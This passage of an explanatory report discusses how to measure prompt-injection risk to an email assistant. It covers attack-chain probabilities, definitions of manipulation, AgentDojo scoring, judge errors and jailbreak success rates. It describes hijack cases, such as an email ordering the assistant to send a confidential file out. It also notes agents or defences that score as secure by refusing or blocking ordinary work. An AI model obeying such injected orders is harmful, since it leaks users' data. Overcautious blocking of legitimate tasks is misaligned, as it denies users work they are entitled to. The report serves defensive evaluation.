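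The hijacking step could be split further, into finding the file, opening it and attaching it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use two sensible rules to decide this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They leave out a step if there is no clear way for its failure to end the attack, and they don't subdivide a step that nearly always succeeds. The assistant is designed to find files, so a separate search step would probably add work and change little. If tests showed that the assistant often obeyed the group but couldn't find the file, the split would be worthwhile.

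### Multiplying the steps

Take as the unit a campaign of 20 emails to one mailbox, the most the group is willing to send. In this invented example, the chance that at least one email reaches the inbox is 0.9. If that happens, the chance that the assistant reads one is 0.8. If it reads one, the chance that it issues the send call is 0.01, and if it does, the chance that the outbound check lets the message through is 0.5. The chance that the whole campaign succeeds is the product:

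P(success) = P(delivered) × P(read | delivered) × P(send call | read) × P(exit | send call)

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0036

The vertical bar means "given that". The group succeeds in 0.36% of campaigns, or about one in 278.

Every figure after the first is conditional on the attack having reached that step. For example, the 0.5 for the outbound check is the share of messages it lets through when a hijacked assistant tries to send them. The share for ordinary outgoing mail would be much higher, and the company could learn nothing about the group from it. All four figures also have to refer to the same unit. A tester who measured the hijacking rate per email would have to convert it to a rate per campaign before multiplying it by the other figures.

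### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The rule is exact, so errors come from the figures people put into it, especially when they measure each step separately and treat the results as conditional probabilities.

Suppose the group writes equal numbers of two kinds of email, blunt and discreet, and that the assistant reads everything that reaches the inbox. The filter lets through 10% of the blunt emails and 90% of the discreet ones. Once the assistant reads them, the blunt emails hijack it 20% of the time and the discreet ones 1% of the time. One team tests the filter on all the emails and finds that 50% get through. Another gives all the emails to the assistant and finds that 10.5% hijack it. Multiplying these results gives 5.25%. The true rate is

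0.5 × 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.01 = 1.45%

because the filter mostly stops the emails that the assistant is worst at resisting. If the discreet emails were also the ones that hijacked the assistant 20% of the time, both teams would report the same averages as before, but the true rate would be 9.05%. (All these figures are invented.) To tell the two cases apart, the testers have to follow the same emails through both steps.

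How the attack reached a step can matter too. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports tests of 20 scenarios in which malicious text reached an agent anywhere from the first turn to the fifth. Up to the third turn, each turn of delay cut the odds of success to roughly a third of what they had been. The paper's log-odds convert to success rates of about 59% at the first turn and 14% at the third, and no attack succeeded at the fourth or fifth. Twenty scenarios are too few to estimate the rate of decline precisely, but the drop is large enough that "the assistant has read the email" covers several different situations. An email that the assistant opens first may be much more dangerous than the same email opened after three others.

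Steps can also succeed more or less cleanly. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every step as either a success or a failure, although a clumsy success early in the attack can make a later step harder. For example, the assistant might issue the send call but also give the employee such an odd summary that she looks closely at the message waiting for her approval. The outbound check would then be more likely to stop the attack than it is after a clean hijacking.

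Several routes may lead to the same goal. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, draw attacks as a graph in which a malicious web page and a poisoned document in a company's files can both end in the same unsafe action. If either of two independent routes is enough and the attacker can try both, the combined probability is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

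Suppose the assistant can also share files by link, and the group has a 0.003 chance (an invented figure) of getting the file that way. Adding the 0.0036 chance for the attachment route gives a total of about 0.0066. The two routes aren't independent, since both begin with the same filter and inbox. This dependence hardly affects the total when the probabilities are this small, but it would if they were larger.

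An attacker who can try only one route will pick the better one, and may switch when the defences change. If the company tightened its attachment check to let through 5% of the group's messages instead of 50%, the group's chance of success through attachments would drop from 0.0036 to 0.00036. A test of that route alone would show a tenfold improvement. But if the group switched to links, its chance would still be 0.003, only a sixth lower than before. Testers who are free to choose the route, as the group would be, can avoid reporting the tenfold figure as the product's improvement. If they test only one route, they have to name that route in the claim.

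### One step or the whole chain

In an end-to-end test, the testers send real campaigns to a working copy of the company's mail system and check whether the file comes out. This catches interactions between steps, including those that nobody thought to list, but it produces few successes. At the invented rate of 0.36%, 100 campaigns would use 2,000 emails and still have a 70% chance of producing no successes. To expect ten successes, the testers would need almost 2,800 campaigns. If every campaign failed, they might not know whether the assistant had resisted or the spam filter had been unusually strict that week.

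To test the hijacking step alone, the testers put the emails straight into the assistant's input and record what it does. At a success rate of 1%, they can expect ten successes from 1,000 runs, so they need a little over a third as many runs as before. Faster runs save even more time, because a program can reset the assistant and start again without going through a mail filter or waiting for an employee to approve messages. The vendor can then add one defence, rerun the same emails and see how much difference it made. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) similarly argues for splitting up risks in general, because people can estimate small, specific steps more rigorously.

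A step test can miss ordinary details. For example, many mail systems add a warning to messages from outside the company, and an assistant might be more careful with a message that carries one. If the testers paste their text directly into the model's input, the warning is missing and the result may be too pessimistic. A company that relies on step tests should therefore also run a few end-to-end campaigns. These would be too few to measure a rate, but they would show whether the test emails arrive looking as they did in the step test and whether the filter stops them all.

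### Assuming that the earlier steps succeed

A test that begins in the middle of an attack has to treat the earlier steps as already done. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of an AI agent called OpenClaw, does this openly. Some of the attacks had two phases. In the first, the agent had to accept the attacker's content, usually by changing one of its own persistent files. The researchers checked this by comparing the files before and after. In the second, the agent had to carry out the harmful action. Where the first phase sometimes failed, they ran separate experiments with the poisoned content already in the files. The first phase then succeeded by design, so they could measure the second on its own.

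The main argument for this approach is that it is cautious. For a given set of emails, the whole chain can't succeed more often than the hijacking step does when every email gets through, because the other steps can only remove successes. If the hijacking rate is 1%, the rate for the whole chain by that route is at most 1%, however bad the spam filter is. The result also stays valid if the company changes its filter or the group finds a way around it.

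This holds only if the assistant meets the email in the test much as it would in a real attack. Content that a researcher puts in a file may differ from what the agent would have written there itself, and an email placed fifth in the queue may be less effective than one that arrives first. Even when the setup is right, the 1% for the hijacking step in the invented example overstates the group's real chance almost threefold, and a company that forgot this might spend money on the assistant that would do more good elsewhere. It is also easy to mix the two kinds of result, as in the OpenClaw study, where some of the second-phase rates combine runs with planted content and runs of the full attack.

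Dehghantanha and Homayoun would go further and assume that the hijacking succeeds as well. They argue that operators have to expect the model to follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and should rely on controls around the model. On that view, the company should measure its outbound check. This is a good way to design a system, and the company would be wise to test the check too, but it would still not know how often the check will have to work. A tired employee with an approval button has far fewer attacks to catch if the assistant obeys one campaign in a hundred than if it obeys one in two.

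### A model that joins attacker, steps and harm

Murray and colleagues, eight of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, extend this kind of arithmetic to a final figure in money. They study attacks that people make with AI's help, mostly on ordinary computer networks. The AI is the attacker's tool in these attacks, whereas it is the target in the email example.

They modelled nine scenarios, each with an attacker at one of RAND's five levels, a type of victim and a method. In one scenario, groups of about ten criminals at OC3 steal and encrypt the data of companies with 75 to 250 employees, then demand a ransom. Without AI, the expected damage per year is

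10 groups × 200 attempts each × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The 0.064 is the product of the success probabilities for eleven steps, two of which the researchers set at 100%. They based the other nine on security companies' reports, government figures and case studies, and an expert reviewed the result. Many of these estimates are uncertain because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet about attacks. For getting malicious code to run on the victim's machines, the researchers' best estimate is 50%, but their range runs from 20% to 90%.

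To estimate what AI adds, the researchers asked cybersecurity experts how each figure would change if the attackers had an AI system able to solve particular benchmark tasks. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. The experts gave estimates with upper and lower limits, discussed them and then revised them. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the starting value for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value. Because a single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, the researchers used human experts only for the ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

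The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, and their detailed published ranges for it come from those runs. With the AI available in late 2025, the estimated chance of a successful attack ranged from 0.44% to 15%, and the estimated yearly damage from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The top of the damage range is about 200 times the bottom, but the range probably still understates the uncertainty, because the simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. They also predicted much smaller increases in damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In some fields the method may not produce a usable number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applied it to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a quantitative minimum.

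None of the percentages apply to the email assistant, but the structure does. It separates the number of attempts from the chance that each one succeeds, and readers can see which figure they would have to dispute to dispute the total. Murray and colleagues also took care not to count a defence twice. For instance, they left out a separate step for avoiding detection because the other steps' chances of success already allowed for it. Similarly, the employee's vigilance in the email example belongs only in the exit step.

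Unlike Murray and colleagues, the company owns a copy of the target, so it can measure the hijacking rate by running the assistant thousands of times and doesn't need experts to guess it. Published success rates, which Shapira and colleagues use, are better than guesses but describe other people's systems. The company would still have to rely on judgement for how many groups will try and how often, because hardly anyone has recorded such attacks.

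### The step for the email assistant

The next part of the assistant's claim, again invented, reads:

The **step (S)** starts when the text of the group's email enters the model's input. It ends when the assistant issues a call to send the confidential file to an address outside the company, or when it finishes the employee's task without doing so. The testers assume that the spam filter has let the email in, and they ignore whether the outbound check would stop the message.

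The vendor's original claim was about the assistant, and this is the step that depends most on the assistant itself. The company can test its spam filter and outbound check separately, and may replace either one without changing the assistant.

The testers should place the group's emails among ordinary mail, in positions where they could really arrive, and keep any warning that the mail system adds. They should also expect a campaign to succeed somewhat more often than the 1% in the example, because that figure allowed for campaigns in which the assistant read only a few of the 20 emails, and in this test it reads them all.

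## Defining the outcome and deciding when manipulation has occurred

The testers still need a rule for which of the email assistant's sent emails count as a success for the group. This rule is harder to write than one for a safe, which no stranger should ever open, because strangers' emails are supposed to influence what the assistant does. For example, the assistant would be failing at its job if it ignored a customer who asked for a delivery date.

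The testers therefore have to separate the influence the company wants from the influence it doesn't. As *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out, the definition of agent security determines which violations a test can observe. An attack outside the definition will never show up in the results, however often it works.

### Four rules for illegitimate influence

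Three invented cases show how the possible rules differ. In the first, the file order, the employee asks for a summary of her mail, and the group's email contains a hidden order to send the confidential file to an outside address. In the second, the printer page, the assistant can also browse the web. The employee asks it which printer to buy, and a seller has written its page to make AI systems favour its product. In the third, the customer's request, she has told the assistant to answer routine mail, and a customer asks for a reply with a delivery date. The file order is clearly an attack, the printer page is debatable, and the customer's request is clearly not an attack.

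The simplest rule is that an assistant has been manipulated if it follows an instruction in the content it reads. This rule applies to the file order, but it also applies to the customer's request, which is also an instruction from a stranger. Whether it applies to the printer page depends on the seller's method. A hidden line telling AI systems to pick this printer is an instruction, but an invented test result isn't, even if it works just as well. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls attacks like the invented test result judgement manipulation. The agent has to read data to make a decision, and the attacker exploits this without getting the agent to mistake the data for a command.

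*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) raises another objection to the instruction rule. Its example is a calendar assistant that sends its user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker orders the assistant to hand over the calendar, and it obeys. Under the instruction rule, this is a successful attack, even though the attacker could have learned the same thing from an ordinary meeting request.

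A better rule asks whether the assistant did something its user hadn't authorised. Siu, He and colleagues argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who authorised it and for what purpose. They divide authorisation into four properties, which *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises:

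- Task alignment: the agent pursues authorised objectives.
- Action alignment: each action serves those objectives.
- Source authorisation: the agent carries out commands only from authenticated sources.
- Data isolation: information stays within privilege boundaries.

Sending the file to a stranger does not help summarize the mail, follows a stranger's command and takes confidential data out of the company, so it violates at least three of the four. Answering the customer violates none, because the employee asked for it.

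The authorisation rule is hard to apply when the user's request is vague. "Deal with my inbox" might or might not cover sending a contract to a supplier. Attacks also tend to work better on such requests. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, groups users' tasks by how much they leave to the agent. In its banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash without added defences succeeded in 66.7% of cases where the user left the most open, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% where the user had specified everything. Unlike people judging a real incident, testers write the employee's request, so they can record in advance what it permits.

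The printer page does not count as manipulation under the authorisation rule, because the employee asked for a recommendation and received one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would still count a biased decision as an attack on the agent's integrity. An employee who overpaid for a bad printer as a result would probably also consider it an attack.

### Comparing with clean content

Another rule compares what the assistant did with what it would have done if the content had been clean. This rule can detect manipulation by the printer page. Suppose the assistant recommends the seller's printer in 30 of 100 runs with an ordinary page and in 55 of 100 with the slanted one. The slant appears to have raised the recommendation rate by about 25 percentage points. The comparison needs many runs because the assistant's answers vary, and it doesn't show which of the 55 recommendations the slant caused.

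The meaning of "clean" is often unclear. If the tester removes the customer's whole email, the assistant sends no reply, so the legitimate reply looks like the result of manipulation. If the tester removes only the objectionable part, someone first has to decide which part that is, which is the question the rule was meant to settle. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data. This would exclude a hidden line addressed to AI systems, but not an invented test result, which is false but still relevant to choosing a printer.

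Dongol avoids the problem by replacing the model instead of the content. He compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and access controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The attacker may send the reference agent any email. An attack counts as a leak only if it lets the attacker distinguish between possible values of the user's data that no email to the reference agent would let them distinguish. The calendar assistant passes because a meeting request would have made the reference agent reveal the calendar too. It fails if the attacker instead makes it include a password reset code, because no email makes the reference agent reveal that code.

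This works well for leaks, but Dongol excludes attacks that make an agent do damage without leaking anything. His method also needs an agent whose plan is fixed before it reads any untrusted content. In an assistant like the one Rescorla describes, the model chooses each tool call as it goes, so there is no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. The method also produces a proof or a counterexample, rather than a success rate, for a model that behaves as badly as the attacker could want, within stated limits.

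### Noninterference

The strictest rule comes from a property called noninterference, which the computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. In Dongol's version it protects secrets: if two runs differ only in their secrets, an outside observer must see the same thing in both. A similar condition can protect actions. Let *r* be the employee's request, *e* and *e′* any two sets of incoming emails, and *A* the protected actions the assistant takes, such as sending a file outside the company. The assistant satisfies the condition if

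A(r, e) = A(r, e′) for every r, e and e′

In other words, nothing a stranger writes can change whether or how the assistant takes a protected action.

The order to send the file violates this condition because the assistant sends the file only when the group's email is present. The customer's request also violates it if replying is a protected action, and if recommendations are protected, every honest printer page that affects a recommendation violates it too. Noninterference therefore works only with a short list of protected actions that strangers should never be able to trigger. A single pair of runs can disprove it, at least if the assistant behaves the same way each time, but no test can confirm it because it covers every possible email.

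Agent designers have treated the idea as a property to prove. FIDES, one such design, labels content by trustworthiness and confidentiality, and checks the labels before each tool call. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one particular agent loop, and its designers deliberately relaxed its protection of secrets to keep it usable. For example, it doesn't track secrets that affect only which branch of a program runs. In CaMeL, another design, one model plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted data, while a second model reads that data and has no tools.

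Dongol's examples show that a strict check can block legitimate replies and a relaxed one can leak private information. In one, an agent with CaMeL-style labels computes a reply from the user's private notes and a stranger's email. The label check stops every such reply, including legitimate ones, so nothing leaks. In another, the agent sends the stranger only a 1 or a 0, depending on the second model's answer to a question. Both digits are public, so they pass the check. A malicious email can still make the answer depend on the notes, and the stranger then learns one fact about them. CaMeL has a stricter mode intended to prevent this, which Dongol didn't model.

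The table shows whether each rule would report manipulation in the three cases.

| Rule | File order | Printer page | Customer's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| It followed an instruction in data | yes | only if the page contains one | yes, wrongly |
| It acted outside what the user authorised | yes | no | no |
| It acted differently than with clean content | yes | yes, if people agree on a clean version | yes, wrongly, if "clean" means no email |
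| Untrusted data affected a protected action | yes | only if recommendations are protected, and then honest pages count too | yes, wrongly, if replies are protected |

The file order counts as manipulation under all four rules. Only the authorisation rule excludes the customer's request without further assumptions. To measure file theft, testers can therefore combine a narrow protected action with a written record of what the user authorised. They should also run the same tasks without the group's emails. If the assistant sometimes sends the file in those runs too, it has a fault that the group didn't cause. A metric for slanted recommendations would need the clean-content comparison, with an agreed clean page and enough runs to compare the two rates.

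### Scoring attacks in AgentDojo

A widely used benchmark for hijacking shows how to turn such a definition into a program. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and injection tasks, which are goals for an attacker, such as getting a security code sent to an outside address. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives the security cases:

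| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each case, the program puts the attacker's text somewhere that a third party could plausibly control and that the agent must read to do the user's task. The agent then uses simulated tools that change the stored emails, bookings or payments. Afterwards, one function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

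Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures:

- Utility without attack is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no malicious text.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

The last two need not add up to 100%. An attack can confuse an agent so badly that it neither finishes the user's task nor carries out the attacker's. An agent can also complete both tasks, which may suit an attacker who doesn't want the user to notice.

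The scores depend on what each function counts as a successful attack. One attacker in the travel setting wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to an outsider. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so it scored 0% on that goal. The score doesn't show which one it did, and a company worried about personal information would want to know.

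Two papers used the same version of AgentDojo, 1.2.1, but defined a successful attack differently, so their attack success rates measure different outcomes. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a strict rule, under which the agent has to complete the attacker's goal with the required details, such as the right recipient. *SecInfer* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the tool the attacker specified. If the group's email makes an assistant send a different file from the one the group wanted, the attack fails under the strict rule but succeeds under the looser one. Taken literally, the looser rule could also count a message the user had asked for as a successful attack.

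### State checks and model judges

AgentDojo's functions inspect the agent's output and the state of the simulated system before and after the run. Many other tests use a language model to review what happened and decide whether the attack succeeded. A model judge saves the work of writing a separate check for each goal, and it can assess outcomes that are hard to check with code, such as whether a summary is misleading.

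A model that judges prompt injection tests has to read text that an attacker wrote to manipulate a language model, so an especially effective attack might hijack the judge as well, as Debenedetti and colleagues warn. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a judge may miss some of the same attacks as the defence it evaluates. In the extreme case, a vendor could build the judge into its product and block everything the judge flags as unsafe. The product would then get a perfect score from that judge, even if attacks that the judge misses still worked.

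Rando and colleagues also note that success in prompt injection is often clear enough to measure directly, for example when an agent sends an unauthorised email. Persuasion can't change the verdict of a program that reads the logs, but the program can miss a successful attack if it checks the wrong place. A check for the confidential file among a message's attachments would miss an assistant that pasted the file's text into the message body. A check of the final state might miss an assistant that sent the file and then deleted the message from the sent folder. For events such as sending mail, the log of tool calls is therefore better evidence than the final state of the mailbox.

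### Agents that fail safely by failing at everything

An attacker who hijacks an agent needs it to be competent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable of the models they tested in 2024 tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. The success rate combines two probabilities:

P(attack succeeds) = P(agent tries to obey) × P(agent completes the task | it tries)

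An attack success rate can be low because the model rarely tries to obey the attacker or because it tries and fails. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on AgentDojo's easiest tasks. Attackers achieved their goal in only 4.24% of cases, but the model completed the user's task in only 24.85%. If the model finished a tenth of the attackers' tasks it attempted (an invented figure), it tried to obey in about 42% of cases. A company that replaced it with a more capable but equally obedient model would see attacks succeed much more often.

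The same experiment included a version of the model with further training. Attack success fell to 0.91% while the share of user tasks completed rose to 31.82%, so general incompetence probably doesn't explain the improvement. Testers can check for incompetence more directly by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't send a file when its own user asks, its failure to send one to the group isn't evidence of resistance. This check is imperfect because an agent might refuse an openly harmful request for reasons unrelated to injection.

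An agent can also appear secure because it is cautious. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero with AgentDojo's default instructions. The records showed that the agent often put off financial actions when it thought the details were incomplete, so the researchers told it that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. A user might well prefer an agent that asks before moving money, but the zero rate didn't show that the agent could tell the attacker's instructions from the user's.

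A defence can also score well by stopping the agent from working. Dongol notes that an access control that denies every tool call is trivially secure under his definition, because the reference agent can't do anything either, so he recommends separately checking whether the agent completes its tasks. Real defences are less extreme, but in *AutoDojo* a filter called PIGuard cut a fixed attack's success rate against DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, while utility without attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

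Some defences' results depend heavily on the choice of test cases. Debenedetti and colleagues had the agent choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data, then removed the others. This cut attack success against GPT-4o to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only involved reading, while the attacker needed to send or change something. In 17% of the security test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the defence couldn't help. A company whose employees mostly ask the assistant to send mail should expect an attack success rate higher than 7.5%.

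Reading the three measures together helps to separate these explanations. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Assistant | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Targeted attack success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 2% | it resists these attacks |
| B | 20% | 18% | 2% | it is too weak, or a defence blocks most of its work |
| C | 90% | 30% | 2% | attacks rarely hijack it but often ruin the user's task |

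To find out which explanation applies to assistant B, the testers can switch off its defences and run the user tasks again. If utility rises to 90%, the defences were blocking legitimate work. If it stays at 20%, the model can't do most of the tasks.

### How a judge's mistakes change the result

Suppose the testers have chosen a good outcome but need a fallible judge, which could be a person, a model or a program, to recognise it. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes.

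Let α be the attack's true success rate. This is the estimand, the true quantity that the measured rate is meant to estimate. A fraction α of attacks really succeed, and the judge marks a share TPR of those. The remaining fraction, 1 − α, fail, and the judge wrongly marks a share FPR of those. On average, then,

measured rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) uses this formula to show how a judge can make equally vulnerable systems look different. The paper is about jailbreaking, but the arithmetic is the same for hijacking. In its example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, but the measured success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. The error rates below follow from those figures.

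| | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |
| Second system | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |

The judge counts too many attacks as successful on the first system and too few on the second. Its overall accuracy doesn't reveal this, and running more tests wouldn't help, because the error is systematic.

Judges' error rates can vary with both the model and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Attacks that use strings of nonsense characters may cause a model to produce confused answers, which some judges mistake for success. A vendor could therefore appear to improve its product by changing how the model words its refusals.

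False positives do the most damage when real successes are rare. Take a true rate of 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% (invented figures):

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288

The measured rate is 2.88%, almost three times the true rate. The judge would mark about 29 of 1,000 runs as successes, but only nine of those would be real.

### Correcting for the judge

If the testers know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards. Rearranging the formula gives

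α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems in the example, this correctly gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5.

The correction works only if the judge's error rates were measured on the same system and the same kind of attack. Using the first system's rates for the second would give (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 27% instead of 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method. To measure it, someone has to review a sample of runs by hand using a written definition of success, because without one even careful reviewers may disagree about which verdicts are mistakes.

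The formula cannot be used if TPR equals FPR, because the judge then flags successes and failures at the same rate and its verdicts carry no information. If the two are close, the formula magnifies errors in the measured rate. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, an error in the measured rate produces an error ten times as large in α.

At low success rates, uncertainty about the FPR can be larger than the success rate itself. Suppose the testers estimated the 2% by checking 200 failed attacks, of which the judge had wrongly marked four as successes. The true FPR could then plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. With a measured rate of 2.88% and a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 0.5% gives an α of about 2.7%, while an FPR of 5% gives a negative number. A negative estimate can't be the true rate, and it isn't proof that the attack never works.

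When successes are rare, it is usually better to have a person check every run the judge has marked, which in the example means reading about 29 runs out of 1,000. If the person makes no mistakes, this removes the false positives and leaves a measured rate of 0.9%, which is too low only because the judge missed a tenth of the real successes. Checking a sample of the unmarked runs helps to estimate how many it missed, although the sample may need to be large.

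### The outcome for the email assistant

The outcome in the assistant's claim, with invented details, reads:

> The **outcome (O)** is a send call that carries a marked file to an address outside the company, when the user has not approved sending that file to that address. The call carries the file if it attaches the file or includes any marked passage from it in the message.

A marked file is a dummy confidential document with unique strings scattered through its text, so that a program can recognise a renamed copy or a pasted paragraph. A paraphrase or translation would lose the strings, so whenever the assistant tries to send a message to an unapproved outside address and the program doesn't flag it, a person should read the message and count it if it reveals the document's contents.

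Before each run, the testers write down which files the employee has approved for which addresses. For a request to summarise mail, the list is empty. Another of Dongol's examples shows why approval has to cover both the file and the address. The user approves a reply, but the system treats this as permission to send the next message, whatever it contains. An injected message carrying private data uses up the permission, and the system never sends the real reply.

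An approval counts only if the employee gives it before the assistant issues the send call. This rule settles the earlier dispute about the message she deleted. The group achieved the outcome if the assistant had issued a send call that was waiting for her approval, but not if it had only saved a draft. For a draft, the testers should still record how close the group came.

Some test tasks should require the assistant to send the marked file legitimately, for example when the employee asks it to email the file to the company's lawyer. These tasks show whether the assistant can still do its job and whether the checking program wrongly reports an approved message. The testers can also send the marked file themselves in various forms to see which ones the program misses. They can use both kinds of trial to estimate the program's false positive rate and true positive rate.

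The outcome leaves out other things the group might achieve, such as deleting mail, slanting a summary or sharing the file by link. It doesn't depend on whether the assistant hides the send from the employee. It also leaves out delayed attacks, because the measured step ends with the employee's current task. Debenedetti and colleagues note that an injection could tell an agent to wait until the user gives it a task with the right tools. *SPA* (2026) describes a design that carries confidentiality and trust labels from one request to the next to deal with such attacks. If the company's assistant remembers earlier tasks, the company needs a second metric that covers several tasks in sequence.

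## Choosing the number to report

Suppose one in 1,000 of the group's emails makes the assistant send out the marked file. The vendor could report a success rate of 0.1%. The company's security staff could reply that the group sends 20 emails to a mailbox, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. One of the testers might add that it took three days to write an email that worked. All three can be right because they describe different quantities.

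| Quantity | What a defender learns | Attacker it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | how often a single malicious input works | one who gets a single try, or who attacks thousands of strangers at once |
| Success within k attempts | the chance that a persistent attacker reaches the goal at least once | one who wants a particular thing and can make a limited number of tries |
| Time or money to first success | how much an attacker must invest before anything works | one who can practise unobserved and gives up when the cost exceeds the likely gain |
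| Amount of material needed | how much text the attacker must plant | one for whom planting the text is the hard part, such as a data poisoner |

A fraudster who sends the same hidden instruction to 100,000 strangers' assistants doesn't care which of them obey. If an average of 0.1% of attempts succeed, the fraudster can expect about 100 victims, whether the weakness is spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of assistant. The criminal group wants one file from one company, so it cares about the chance that at least one of its emails works.

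### Attacks and goals

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many published "attack success rates" give the share of attack goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed, as the name suggests they would. They also note that studies differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. A researcher can therefore raise the rate just by allowing more tries.

Their remedy is to write down a probabilistic threat model before measuring anything. The model has three parts. The success criterion defines which outputs count as a success. The goal distribution describes which goals attackers might pursue and how common each is. The conditions cover the attackers' constraints, resources and information, such as whether they can develop the attack on the target system itself. The researcher must also choose an aggregation rule, which turns the results of individual tries into one verdict per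 goal.

For a goal *g*, let *p<sub>g</sub>* be the chance that a single try succeeds. If the tries at each goal are independent, the first two quantities in the table are

success per attempt = average of p<sub>g</sub> over the goals

success within k attempts = average of 1 − (1 − p<sub>g</sub>)<sup>k</sup> over the goals

These are different quantities, so measuring either one more precisely doesn't make them comparable. The email assistant's claim already has a success criterion (the outcome) and most of the conditions (the group's access and budget), but it still lacks an aggregation rule. The goal distribution is simple because the group wants only one file, although the employee's requests will vary.

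Chouldechova and colleagues use a study by Huang and colleagues to show what can go wrong. The study compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Generation exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The reported success rates were 0.89 for generation exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

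For generation exploitation, the researchers collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and the goal counted as achieved if the judge accepted that response. GCG got one response per goal, after a 500-step search. With 392 tries, an attacker who has a 1% chance each time succeeds at least once in 98% of cases. Generation exploitation may still be the better method, but comparing these two rates doesn't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 tries, using strings it built during its search.

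They also examined a study that gave each of 17 jailbreaking methods about 50 tries per goal. They sent each of its 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with no jailbreak added and at a very random setting. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but some elaborate jailbreaks may have been no better than repeating the plain request 50 times.

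Testers of the email assistant can use this baseline by sending 20 identical emails that openly ask for the file. If a more elaborate campaign does no better, its success probably owes more to repetition than to the testers' skill.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

An attacker fails altogether only if every try fails. If each try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

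1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

At 5% per try, 25 tries give a chance of 72%. But suppose that half the scenarios in a test never fall to the attack and the other half fall 10% of the time (invented figures). The average is still 5% per try, but the chance of success within 25 tries, averaged over the scenarios, is

½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>) ≈ 46%

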